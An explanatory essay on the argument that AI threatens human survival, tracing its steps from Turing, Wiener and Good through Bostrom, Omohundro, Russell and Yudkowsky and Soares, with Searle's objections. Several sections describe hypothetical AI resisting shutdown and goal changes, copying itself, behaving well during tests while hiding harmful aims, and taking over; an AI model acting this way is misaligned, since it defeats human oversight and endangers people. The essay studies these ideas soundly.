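# The argument that AI threatens human survival because intelligence is information processing

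## The argument and its five steps

One argument that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens human survival starts from the claim that thinking is information processing. Machines can process information too, the argument goes, and they will come to do it better than people, who will then permanently lose control of them. Mathematicians stated parts of the argument in the 1950s and 1960s, when machines could match people only at a few narrow tasks. Academic philosophers mostly ignored it for decades afterwards, but it had reached a general audience by the middle of the 2010s.

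A popular version comes from the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, in a TED talk of June 2016, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris offers three assumptions and challenges the audience to find something wrong with one of them. The first is that intelligence "is a matter of information processing in physical systems". Harris points out that computers already outdo people at some narrow tasks, and that brains, which are only atoms, produce general intelligence, the ability to think flexibly across many domains. The second assumption is that people will keep improving their machines because intelligence is so valuable. They want to cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and to understand economies and the climate better. In Harris's view, the pace does not matter, because any steady progress will eventually reach general intelligence, and only something on the scale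 of a nuclear war would stop it. The third assumption is that humans are not near the peak of intelligence. Harris pictures a line with a chicken low down, ordinary people further up and the mathematician John von Neumann a little above them, and thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the line goes on much further.

These assumptions support the conclusion that people will build superintelligent AI. Harris addresses them to listeners who doubt that it is possible, "much less inevitable". *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, also presents them as grounds for expecting superintelligent AI. Whether such AI would be dangerous is a separate question, as one of Harris's own examples shows. He imagines that engineers build a perfectly safe design at the first attempt, an oracle that behaves exactly as they intended.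 All three assumptions hold in that case, and nobody has lost control of the machine. Harris still foresees extreme inequality, mass unemployment, and rival states that panic at a rumour that some company is six months ahead, but these troubles come from people.

Elsewhere in the talk, Harris argues that people could lose control of AI. He worries that they will build machines so much more competent than themselves that "the slightest divergence" between the machines' goals and human goals could destroy humanity. He compares this to how people treat ants. People do not hate ants and often step over them on the pavement, but they wipe out a colony without a qualm when it is in the way of a new building. Harris is making separate claims here about what competence allows, about goals, and about how badly things would end. Together with his other claims, these form an argument in five steps.

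1. Intelligence is information processing, which machines can do. The first half is a definition, since it fixes what "intelligence" is to mean. The second half is a claim about what is possible.
2. Machine intelligence will pass the human level. This is a forecast, partly about what engineers can build and partly about what people will choose to build.
3. Greater intelligence brings greater power over events. This is a causal claim: add intelligence, and influence over the world follows.
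4. Such systems may pursue aims that conflict with ours, and people could not correct them. This joins a causal claim, about how machines come to have the aims they have, to a forecast that attempts at correction would fail.
5. The loss of control would be permanent and could end humanity or its freedom. This is a forecast, and it reaches furthest into the future.

Step 1 is Harris's assumption that intelligence is information processing. Step 2 combines his other two assumptions, that intelligence can exceed the human level and that people will keep building more intelligent machines. Steps 3, 4 and 5 need separate support.

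What counts as evidence against a step depends on the kind of claim it makes. An experiment can't refute a definition, but a definition can mislead, for instance by grouping together things that behave differently. A causal claim can be tested on existing cases, such as clever people with little power. For a forecast, there is only indirect evidence until the date arrives. Steps 4 and 5 contain the words "may" and "could", so they describe a risk. Harris goes further and finds it "very difficult to see how" the gains in AI won't destroy us or inspire us to destroy ourselves.

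### From thermostats to chess programs

Information processing means taking in signals and using rules or learned patterns to turn them into outputs. A household thermostat is a simple example. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the chosen setting, and turns the heating on or off accordingly.

A chess program fits the same definition, though much more happens between input and output. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described how the simplest game-playing machines of the time worked. The machine scores each legal move using numerical weights for factors such as pieces won or lost and their mobility, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine also keeps a record of past games, and from time to time it stops playing to work out which weights would best correspond to the games won rather than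 those lost. It then plays on with the new weights. The chess machines of 1960 played a fair amateur game. In checkers, Wiener reported, a learning machine could clearly outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

The thermostat and the learning program differ in how many signals they take in, how much they do with them, and whether the rule changes with experience. Few people would call a thermostat intelligent. Step 1 must therefore mean that intelligence is a certain kind of information processing, not that all information processing is intelligence. It doesn't specify which kind. In philosophy, computationalism is the broader view that thinking is information processing of the right kind.

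The argument starts by describing AI as a tool for processing information, partly because hardly anyone disputes that description. People build computers to calculate, sort and predict, and computers do those things. The description also assumes nothing about feelings or malice. Harris says that the machines might treat people with disregard "whether they're conscious or not". Finally, it puts brains and computers in the same category, which makes it possible to speak of one overtaking the other. But a tool, described this way, has no obvious aims of its own and no obvious way to escape its owner's control, so whatever makes it dangerous has to be introduced in steps 3 and 4.

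Step 1 also relies on substrate independence, the claim that the same information processing can run on different physical materials, such as neurons or chips. For example, a chess program can choose the same moves on a laptop and on a phone. The argument extends this idea to everything a mind does. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), an earlier and shorter version of his case, Harris wrote that the "salty porridge" in our heads has achieved general intelligence and that there is no reason to believe a suitably advanced digital computer couldn't do the same.

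The philosopher David Chalmers gives a more careful argument in the same spirit in *The Singularity* (2010). It rests on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. He also argues that people will be able to emulate this machine, and that the emulation would be a human-level AI. He measures intelligence here by behaviour alone, so the conclusion does not depend on whether the emulation would be conscious or really understand anything.

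### Superintelligence, control and catastrophe

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. The exact threshold is a matter of choice. Chalmers uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Step 2, read strictly, requires only AI+.

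Writers also disagree about whether greater speed counts as greater intelligence. Harris asks his audience to imagine a "superintelligent" AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he says, so the machine would do about 20,000 years of human intellectual work in a week. Chalmers treats intelligence and speed as separate, so speeding up a system does not by itself make it more intelligent. By that usage, Harris's machine would be faster than the research team but no more intelligent, though it might be as hard to keep up with as a more intelligent machine.

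Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions matter to them. This is different from harm, since a weapon that obeys its owner perfectly can kill many people, and a system that nobody can switch off might keep doing useful work for years.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of this definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) quotes on the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. The philosopher Toby Ord defines the term similarly in *The Precipice* (2020), where it covers extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and an irreversible dystopia. Step 5 can therefore be true even if nobody dies, for example if people permanently lose any say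 over their future.

Existential security is the opposite condition. The term has two uses, and Ord's is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The forum post *What is existential security?* includes Ord's arithmetic from *The Precipice*. At a constant 1% risk of existential catastrophe per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which Ord puts at only 5% of its history so far. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be a little over 90%. The post adds that the risk need not fall forever if it is small enough, since a steady risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. Whether the risk falls or stays constant, existential security depends on the total risk over the whole future, so a single safe decade is weak evidence that it has been reached.

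The political scientist Nathan Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, uses the same term for a framework for security policy. National security protects a state, while existential security in Sears's sense protects humankind from human-made dangers that could bring down civilization or end the species. Ord's term names a condition that the world might reach. Hobson and Corry note that the difference between a threat and a risk complicates moving between the two senses. A threat implies a direct chain of causes leading to harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that make some future harm possible, and may be distant and uncertain. From here on, the term has Ord's sense unless Sears's name is attached to it.

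### Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry about control dates back to the first digital computers, and it appeared in fiction before that. In about 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the basic principles of computation, gave a lecture, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, to the '51 Society in Manchester. He asked the audience to assume for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible, and to consider the consequences. He said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

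In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species should feel greatly humbled. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". His tone in these talks is partly ironic, and scholars still disagree about how literally he meant them. Either way, he moves almost directly from superior intelligence to control and says very little about what the machines would want.

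Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*, which is mainly about speed and badly stated purposes, adds aims to the argument. Wiener argued that people are slow to understand fast machines and may understand them too late, like a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall. He was answering the popular belief that a machine must always remain open to human interference because humans made it. He warned that if we use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

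In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine that learns strategy from war games could win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival, if the rules of the game leave out what the country cares about. Neither example requires a machine more intelligent than people. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, but he thought machines could still outperform their makers at particular tasks. He therefore reaches much of step 4 without relying on step 2.

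The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, supplied the idea of machines that improve machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

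Writers who quote the passage often stop there, as Chalmers does. James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, quotes the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Barrat also points out the opening line of Good's paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good began from the opposite worry, that humanity might not survive without such a machine, and addressed its control only as a condition. Barrat interviewed Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years, who said Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

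Forty-five years later, Chalmers turned Good's passage into numbered premises: there will be human-level AI; if there is human-level AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Each premise is conditional on there being no "defeater", such as a disaster, a lack of interest, or a deliberate effort to prevent it. The conclusion is only that there will be superintelligence (AI++), which is also as far as Harris's three assumptions go. Chalmers separately discusses how to secure a good outcome.

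## Why defenders think the argument succeeds

The rest of the argument, from superintelligence to catastrophe, comes mainly from other people, and its strongest version combines their work. Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out, between about 2008 and 2014, why a machine might resist its makers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, blamed the danger on giving machines fixed objectives. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the problem for two decades, rebuilt the argument around how companies now train AI.

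### What the brain shows

The case for step 1 starts from Harris's point that brains are only atoms. Matter can therefore be intelligent if its parts are arranged the right way. Anyone who accepts this but denies that a machine could be intelligent has to name something that neurons do and no other material could, and defenders don't think anyone has done so.

Computers already provide a modest example of substrate independence. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, discusses it in the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* Engineers designed digital computers so that exactly the same model can run on physically different pieces of hardware. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but the model can outlast any machine it runs on, so Hinton calls it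 "immortal". Hardware that worked more like a brain, exploiting the quirks of its own parts, would use far less power, but what it had learned would be lost when the hardware failed.

Defenders also claim that a chip could do what a brain does. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch how in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose that at any moment each neuron is either firing or silent. A large bank of transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, could record which neurons are firing, and fixed circuits could apply the rules for which ones fire next. Yudkowsky and Soares call this model naive, because real neural signals vary in strength and timing, and a device with fixed rules could not learn. To allow for this, they assume hundreds of transistors per neuron and a thousand changes of state for every signal. They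 also concede that scientists have not agreed on how many transistors it would take to simulate the process that makes a neuron fire. The sketch is meant to show how fast such a device could be, but it also illustrates substrate independence. If only the pattern of activity matters for thinking, the choice of material is an engineering problem.

### Faster, larger and easy to copy

Step 2 needs a reason to think machines will not stall at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that humans are a young species and that accidents of biology have limited their brains. A wider birth canal, for example, would allow larger heads but make walking upright harder. By contrast, engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

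Bostrom compares brains and machines in more detail in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The research group AI Impacts reprints the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The table gives the passage's main figures.

| | Human brain | Digital machine |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one element | about 200 cycles per second | about 2 billion cycles per second |
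| Speed of internal signals | at most 120 metres per second | up to the speed of light, 300 million metres per second |
| Number of elements | just under 100 billion neurons | as many as fit in a warehouse, or several |
| Working memory | four or five items at a time | no comparable limit |
| Long-term memory | about a billion bits, on one estimate | about 100 times that in a cheap 2014 smartphone |
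| Copying | slow, and each child starts out helpless | exact copies, as many as the hardware can hold |

The speed of its hardware affects what a mind can do. Because neurons are slow, anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, which works better for recognizing a face than for long division. Slow signals also limit the brain's size. If any two parts must exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across. Bostrom estimates that an electronic system could meet the same requirement at the size of a dwarf planet.

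Bostrom granted in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers, and MIRI concedes that chips use far more energy than brains for the work they do. But hardware, unlike the brain, keeps improving.

Copying may matter more than any of the speeds. Bostrom points out that large groups of people waste much of their effort because their members want different things, a problem that identical programs with a common goal would not have. Hinton argues that such copies could also share what they learn. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects others, and it learns by changing them. Suppose that a thousand identical copies of a network each process a different collection of documents. For each copy, the training program calculates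 how the weights should change based on that collection. It then averages the thousand sets of changes and applies the average to every copy. The copies are still identical, and each has now learned from all thousand collections.

Copies of a digital model can pool what they learn because a given weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains have the same wiring, so a teacher can't pass the changes in her brain's connections to a pupil. She has to explain or demonstrate, and the pupil has to work out the rest. Hinton thinks pooling explains why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and this is part of why he believes that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us". MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) reports that he was still addressing the risk of an AI takeover in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. Pooling would be an advantage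 even if each copy were no quicker or cleverer than a person. But the copies must store what they know in the same format, and Bostrom notes that the first emulations of human brains, for instance, would not be able to swap memories this way.

### A week that lasts 20,000 years

Harris gets his 20,000 years by assuming that thinking speeds up in proportion to circuit speed. A machine a million times faster would do a million weeks of human thinking, or about 19,200 years' worth, in one week. In *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us* (2016), a written version of the talk, he applies the same reasoning to an arms race, where a six-month lead becomes a 500,000-year lead.

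The doubtful part is the assumption that thinking speeds up in proportion to transistor speed, since a single thought may take many transistor operations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. To allow for the doubt, they suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural signal. On that assumption, the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person and do about 190 years of thinking in a week.

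That figure describes what existing components allow in principle, and a particular AI may be much slower. A contributor to the online discussion *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that chips made with 2024 technology could run an AI up to about a million times faster, but only on expensive, specialized hardware. An AI that escaped onto ordinary computers would run so slowly that it would be "effectively dead".

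Research also requires experiments, which take time, so MIRI accepts that a civilization that thought 10,000 times faster than ours might not develop technology 10,000 times faster. It expects fast thinkers to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations so that they need fewer slow, expensive tests. This would reduce the time spent on experiments, though nobody knows by how much.

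Good's intelligence explosion would widen the gap further. Suppose engineers spend a year improving an AI system until it is as good at AI research as they are. They set thousands of copies to work on its successor. With so many fast researchers, the next improvement takes less than a year, and the resulting system is better at AI research than the engineers. Each later system is more capable than the one before and builds its successor faster.

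Omohundro adds a reason to expect machines to improve themselves. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, he points out that a system that improves its own algorithms or its rate of learning will perform better at everything it does afterward, so few other actions would serve its goal as well. Whether this self-improvement speeds up or stalls depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Step 2 doesn't strictly need an intelligence explosion, since on Harris's view steady progress will reach the same point. The explosion matters more for how much warning people would have.

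### From intelligence to power

Defenders often argue for step 3 by pointing to chess, where programs running on a laptop beat the best human players. MIRI quotes Russell, who asks his audience to think of the whole world as a larger chessboard, on which machines may one day consider more information, look further ahead and make better moves. A beginner who plays against Stockfish, the leading chess program, cannot predict which moves will beat her, but she can be sure that she will lose. Defenders think people would be in the same position against a superintelligence, and that being unable to say how it would win is no reason to feel safe.

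In chess, both sides start with the same pieces and have to obey the rules, but real conflicts are not like that. This could help people, who start with the factories, the armies and the power supply. MIRI thinks the machine would gain more, because it could invent new tools. The institute expects a superintelligence to win mainly because it would have better technology, just as a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a small lead can be enough. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered and relied on fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. European diseases complicate the example, since they did much of the killing. Other defenders point to humanity's dominance over other animals.

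Machines could also gain power without fighting people for it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* sets out the later steps of the argument, with reasons, and describes two routes to catastrophe. In one, a superhuman system quickly destroys humanity with powerful new technology. In the other, AI systems gradually accumulate wealth and influence, because they are better than people at getting them, until they control the future. The slower route requires a lasting advantage but no sudden jump in intelligence.

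### Why a clever machine need not be a good one

A powerful machine is dangerous only if it uses its power against people. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. This claim, the orthogonality thesis, implies that a superintelligence would not have to be wise, though many people expect it to be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and such skill can serve any end. A brilliant planner could devote itself to curing diseases or to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

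Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent being might keep counting sand even if it saw that doing so was pointless. According to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom notes that the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommend. It might be highly intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that are supposed to motivate it. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires.

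Some philosophers would call such an agent irrational, and Bostrom does not object. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning and would schedule painful events for Tuesdays. A machine is dangerous because of its ability to plan, so it would be no safer if it did not count as fully rational.

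The thesis has limits, some of which Bostrom states. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Even this claim rules out the common reassurance that enough intelligence would bring good goals with it.

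### The chess robot and the off switch

Bostrom and Omohundro argue that even a goal that sounds harmless, such as counting sand, might be dangerous because of what a machine would do to achieve it. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same means. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot is powerful enough to predict the results of its actions, and it chooses the ones that best serve that goal.

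Suppose the owner of a chess-playing robot reaches for the off switch. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so by its own standard almost any action that prevents the shutdown is better than allowing it. It doesn't need to fear death to resist. Omohundro, who returned to the point in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble understanding it. Reprogramming the robot to play checkers would also mean less chess in the future, so the robot has a reason to protect its goal.

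The chess robot also has reasons to expand. Playing better chess takes more computing power, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, notes that money would be useful for buying chess books and hiring tutors. Copies of the program on other people's computers would make the loss of any one machine matter less. If the owner puts up barriers to stop the robot from changing its own code, it will treat them as further problems to solve. Its goal includes no concern for the people it might hurt. Omohundro warns that unless its designers are very careful, it will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

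A more modest goal might not help. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and the checks use up nothing it cares about, it has no reason to stop.

Bostrom lists five convergent means: self-preservation, protection of goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He adds more qualifications than Omohundro does. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it, and rivals of similar strength may leave it little to take. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filling in their tax returns, without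 feeling an urge to do it.

Defenders also disagree about how consistent such machines would be. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become increasingly like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory, because inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and fuel driving in circles. Bostrom replies that an agent may lose little by keeping some inconsistencies if it never meets anyone able to exploit them. This matters because the chess robot is frightening only if it pursues its goal single-mindedly. MIRI gives a different reason to expect single-mindedness. Long and difficult projects keep going wrong, so a system that can finish them must adapt and keep steering toward the same result. Companies want AI that can do this, and MIRI thinks the same persistence would lead a machine to treat human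 interference as one more obstacle.

### Ants, wishes and squirrels

If Bostrom is right on both points, a machine could destroy people without any ill will. He describes a machine that calculates the digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more digits. Once it expected more digits without people's help, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Harris compares people to ants killed by builders who gain nothing from their deaths. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Soares makes the same comparison, with a skyscraper as the building.

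In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the comparison by asking what people would be like if they did what ants would want, as ants understand the world. In one version, these people never develop a theory of infectious disease and are helpless when a bad one strikes. So even goodwill toward a much less capable species could go wrong if it meant doing only what that species wished.

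The comparison with ants has an obvious gap, because ants had no part in building people or choosing what people care about, while engineers build AI and it seems that they could give it goals that leave room for us. Russell answers in *Human Compatible* (2019) that people can't be trusted to specify such goals. In what he calls the standard model of AI research, engineers fix an objective, and success means that the machine gets better at achieving it. But any objective they write down is likely to leave out things that people value, and nothing in the objective would stop the machine from destroying them. In one of his thought experiments, a geoengineering robot makes the oceans less acidic and asphyxiates humanity in the process.

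If a weak machine has a bad objective, its owners can notice the damage and change the objective. A superintelligent machine would have the same reasons as the chess robot to stop them. Russell's account in effect combines Wiener's warning about purposes with instrumental convergence. Bad objectives can also be commercially tempting. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI whose sole objective is to increase a company's revenue. The company might profit from it for quite a while before the harm to everyone else became clear.

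Russell thinks the flaw can be fixed. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to consult people and defer to them. His version of step 4 is therefore a warning about one way of building AI, and another way might be safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic, because they doubt that engineers can give a machine any chosen objective. MIRI compares Russell's problem to stories about careless wishes, but thinks developers don't yet know how to make a wish that the machine will carry out. The resources for the book's second chapter describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers write a training procedure called gradient descent, which scores the network's output, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would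 have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This produces a vast collection of numbers that works, but nobody wrote its aims or can yet reliably identify them by examining the numbers.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use biology to explain why these aims would differ from the intended ones. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal pass on its genes, but squirrels know nothing about genes. They hoard nuts by instinct, because hoarders were more likely to survive the winter. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because sweet food used to be nourishing. Once people became clever enough to manufacture sweets, they could satisfy that taste with food that didn't nourish them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of training. An AI that earns high scores for helpful answers might come to care about being helpful, but it might equally come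 to care about getting approval, since much of the training data fits both. They take the flattery of recent chatbots as an early sign of this. A more capable AI would find ways, unavailable during training, to satisfy its odd aims, as people did with sugar.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) had earlier made a similar but more cautious argument, that AI trained like today's models "could" learn very undesirable goals unless people make a substantial effort to prevent it. The evolutionary examples support this claim, since they show that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that care about another. They are not enough to show that this is nearly certain to happen with AI, because nobody directed natural selection, while AI companies can inspect a model and change its training. The forum post *Selective breeding as a better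 analogy for gradient descent* makes this objection, arguing that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than raw natural selection.

### Only one chance

Engineers usually get difficult things right by failing several times first. MIRI argues that this won't work for superintelligence, because the makers of the first AI that could take over won't be able to correct their mistakes. They also can't rely on earlier tests. If an AI has harmful aims but is too weak to escape correction, its best policy is to behave well and wait, so it will pass the same tests as a safe system. MIRI compares relying on such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power. Harris likewise thinks that "we only have one chance to get the initial conditions right" with a superintelligence that can change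 itself.

Defenders think step 5 follows from the earlier steps. A machine that protects its goals, keeps itself running and spreads its copies widely would be hard to correct, and the people trying to correct it would be less capable than the machine. MIRI also gives reasons to expect extinction and not just defeat. People depend on air, water and sunlight, which a machine could put to other uses. People might also build a second superintelligence with rival goals, which gives the first one a reason to get rid of them. Or they might die as a side effect, if self-replicating machines gave off so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable within months.

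MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Others who accept much of the same reasoning are less sure. MIRI quotes Hinton as once giving 10% over the next 20 years and another time giving more than 50%, with no timeframe. AI Impacts finds the argument "suggestive but not watertight", and its version assumes that people make no special effort to reduce the risk.

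Harris also answers people who accept the danger but think it is 50 or 100 years away. He calls this a "total non sequitur". If machines keep improving, superintelligence will arrive at some point, and nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely. A distant date is reassuring only if the safety work would be finished by then, and Harris doubts that 50 years is a long time for one of the greatest challenges the species will ever face. Russell similarly wants safety research to begin as soon as possible, because the date is unknown. A late date would not affect the other steps of the argument, since only step 2 depends on when machines overtake people.

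## The objection that thinking is more than information processing

Several philosophers have taken up the defenders' challenge to name something that neurons do and chips could not. Some name consciousness (having experiences), some name understanding (grasping what words and symbols mean), and others name tasks that they think no machine could ever perform. People often treat these claims as one, but only the third would stop the argument, because steps 2 to 5 are about what machines do. A machine that feels nothing and understands nothing might still design a weapon or outmanoeuvre a government.

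### The Chinese room

The best-known objection to computationalism is about understanding. The philosopher John Searle raised it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story leaves that out. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

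Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives others, identifying them only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in stories and questions, and they treat what he hands back as answers. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

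Searle later restated the argument as three premises and a conclusion, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Programs are purely formal, so they handle symbols by shape alone. Human minds have contents, since thoughts are about things. Handling symbols by shape is not enough to give them content. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

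Searle's objection allows for thinking machines. He held that brains are machines that think, and in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) he allowed that it might be possible to build a thinking machine from silicon chips or vacuum tubes. But the machine would have to reproduce whatever the brain does to cause thought, just as an artificial heart has to pump blood, which a computer model of a heart doesn't do. Searle therefore rejects substrate independence only if it means that running the same program is enough for thought.

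The most common reply is that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block respond that there might then be two minds in one head. In Cole's example, the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle or draw on his memories. If anyone understands those questions, it is someone other than Searle, so we can infer little from his own ignorance. This removes Searle's main evidence that nobody in the room understands Chinese, though it doesn't prove that anyone does.

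Chalmers attacks the premises with a parody. In it, recipes are purely formal, and form alone is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe could never produce a crumbly cake. The mistake is to treat the cake as the recipe. Likewise, a running computer, unlike a program on paper, is a physical system with causes and effects. Some philosophers think that meaning comes from such causes. Roughly, a state inside a system is about kiwis if it is connected in the right way to the presence of kiwis. Searle rejected these theories, and philosophers still disagree about them.

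Whoever is right about understanding, Searle's example takes perfect performance for granted. It can't also be evidence that machines will perform badly.

### A computer with no aims of its own

Searle made a more radical argument in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He now held that computation itself depends on an observer. In his view, a person who adds two and two is really computing, whatever anyone else thinks, but a pocket calculator only passes through electrical states that people interpret as addition. In a letter to The New York Review of Books later that year, he made the same point about information, which he said exists in books, computers and temperature gauges only in a derivative form that depends on conscious minds. Even a thermostat, then, would process information only relative to the people who interpret it.

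Searle therefore concluded that computers have no beliefs or desires and cannot set out to destroy us. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes him as saying that they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He granted that someone could program robots to kill every human in sight, but the motive would then be the programmer's.

Other philosophers dispute the premise. Searle claimed that people could interpret even the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. Block, Chalmers and John Haugeland reply that a computer differs from a wall however anyone interprets them. If the user had pressed a different key, the computer would have gone into a different state, as the program specifies, and nothing similar is true of the wall. John Preston argues in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that computers literally compute,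 but only because someone has assigned labels to their internal states. Even if he is right, the effects of those states don't depend on the labels, so an autopilot keeps an aircraft level whether or not anyone is interpreting its circuits.

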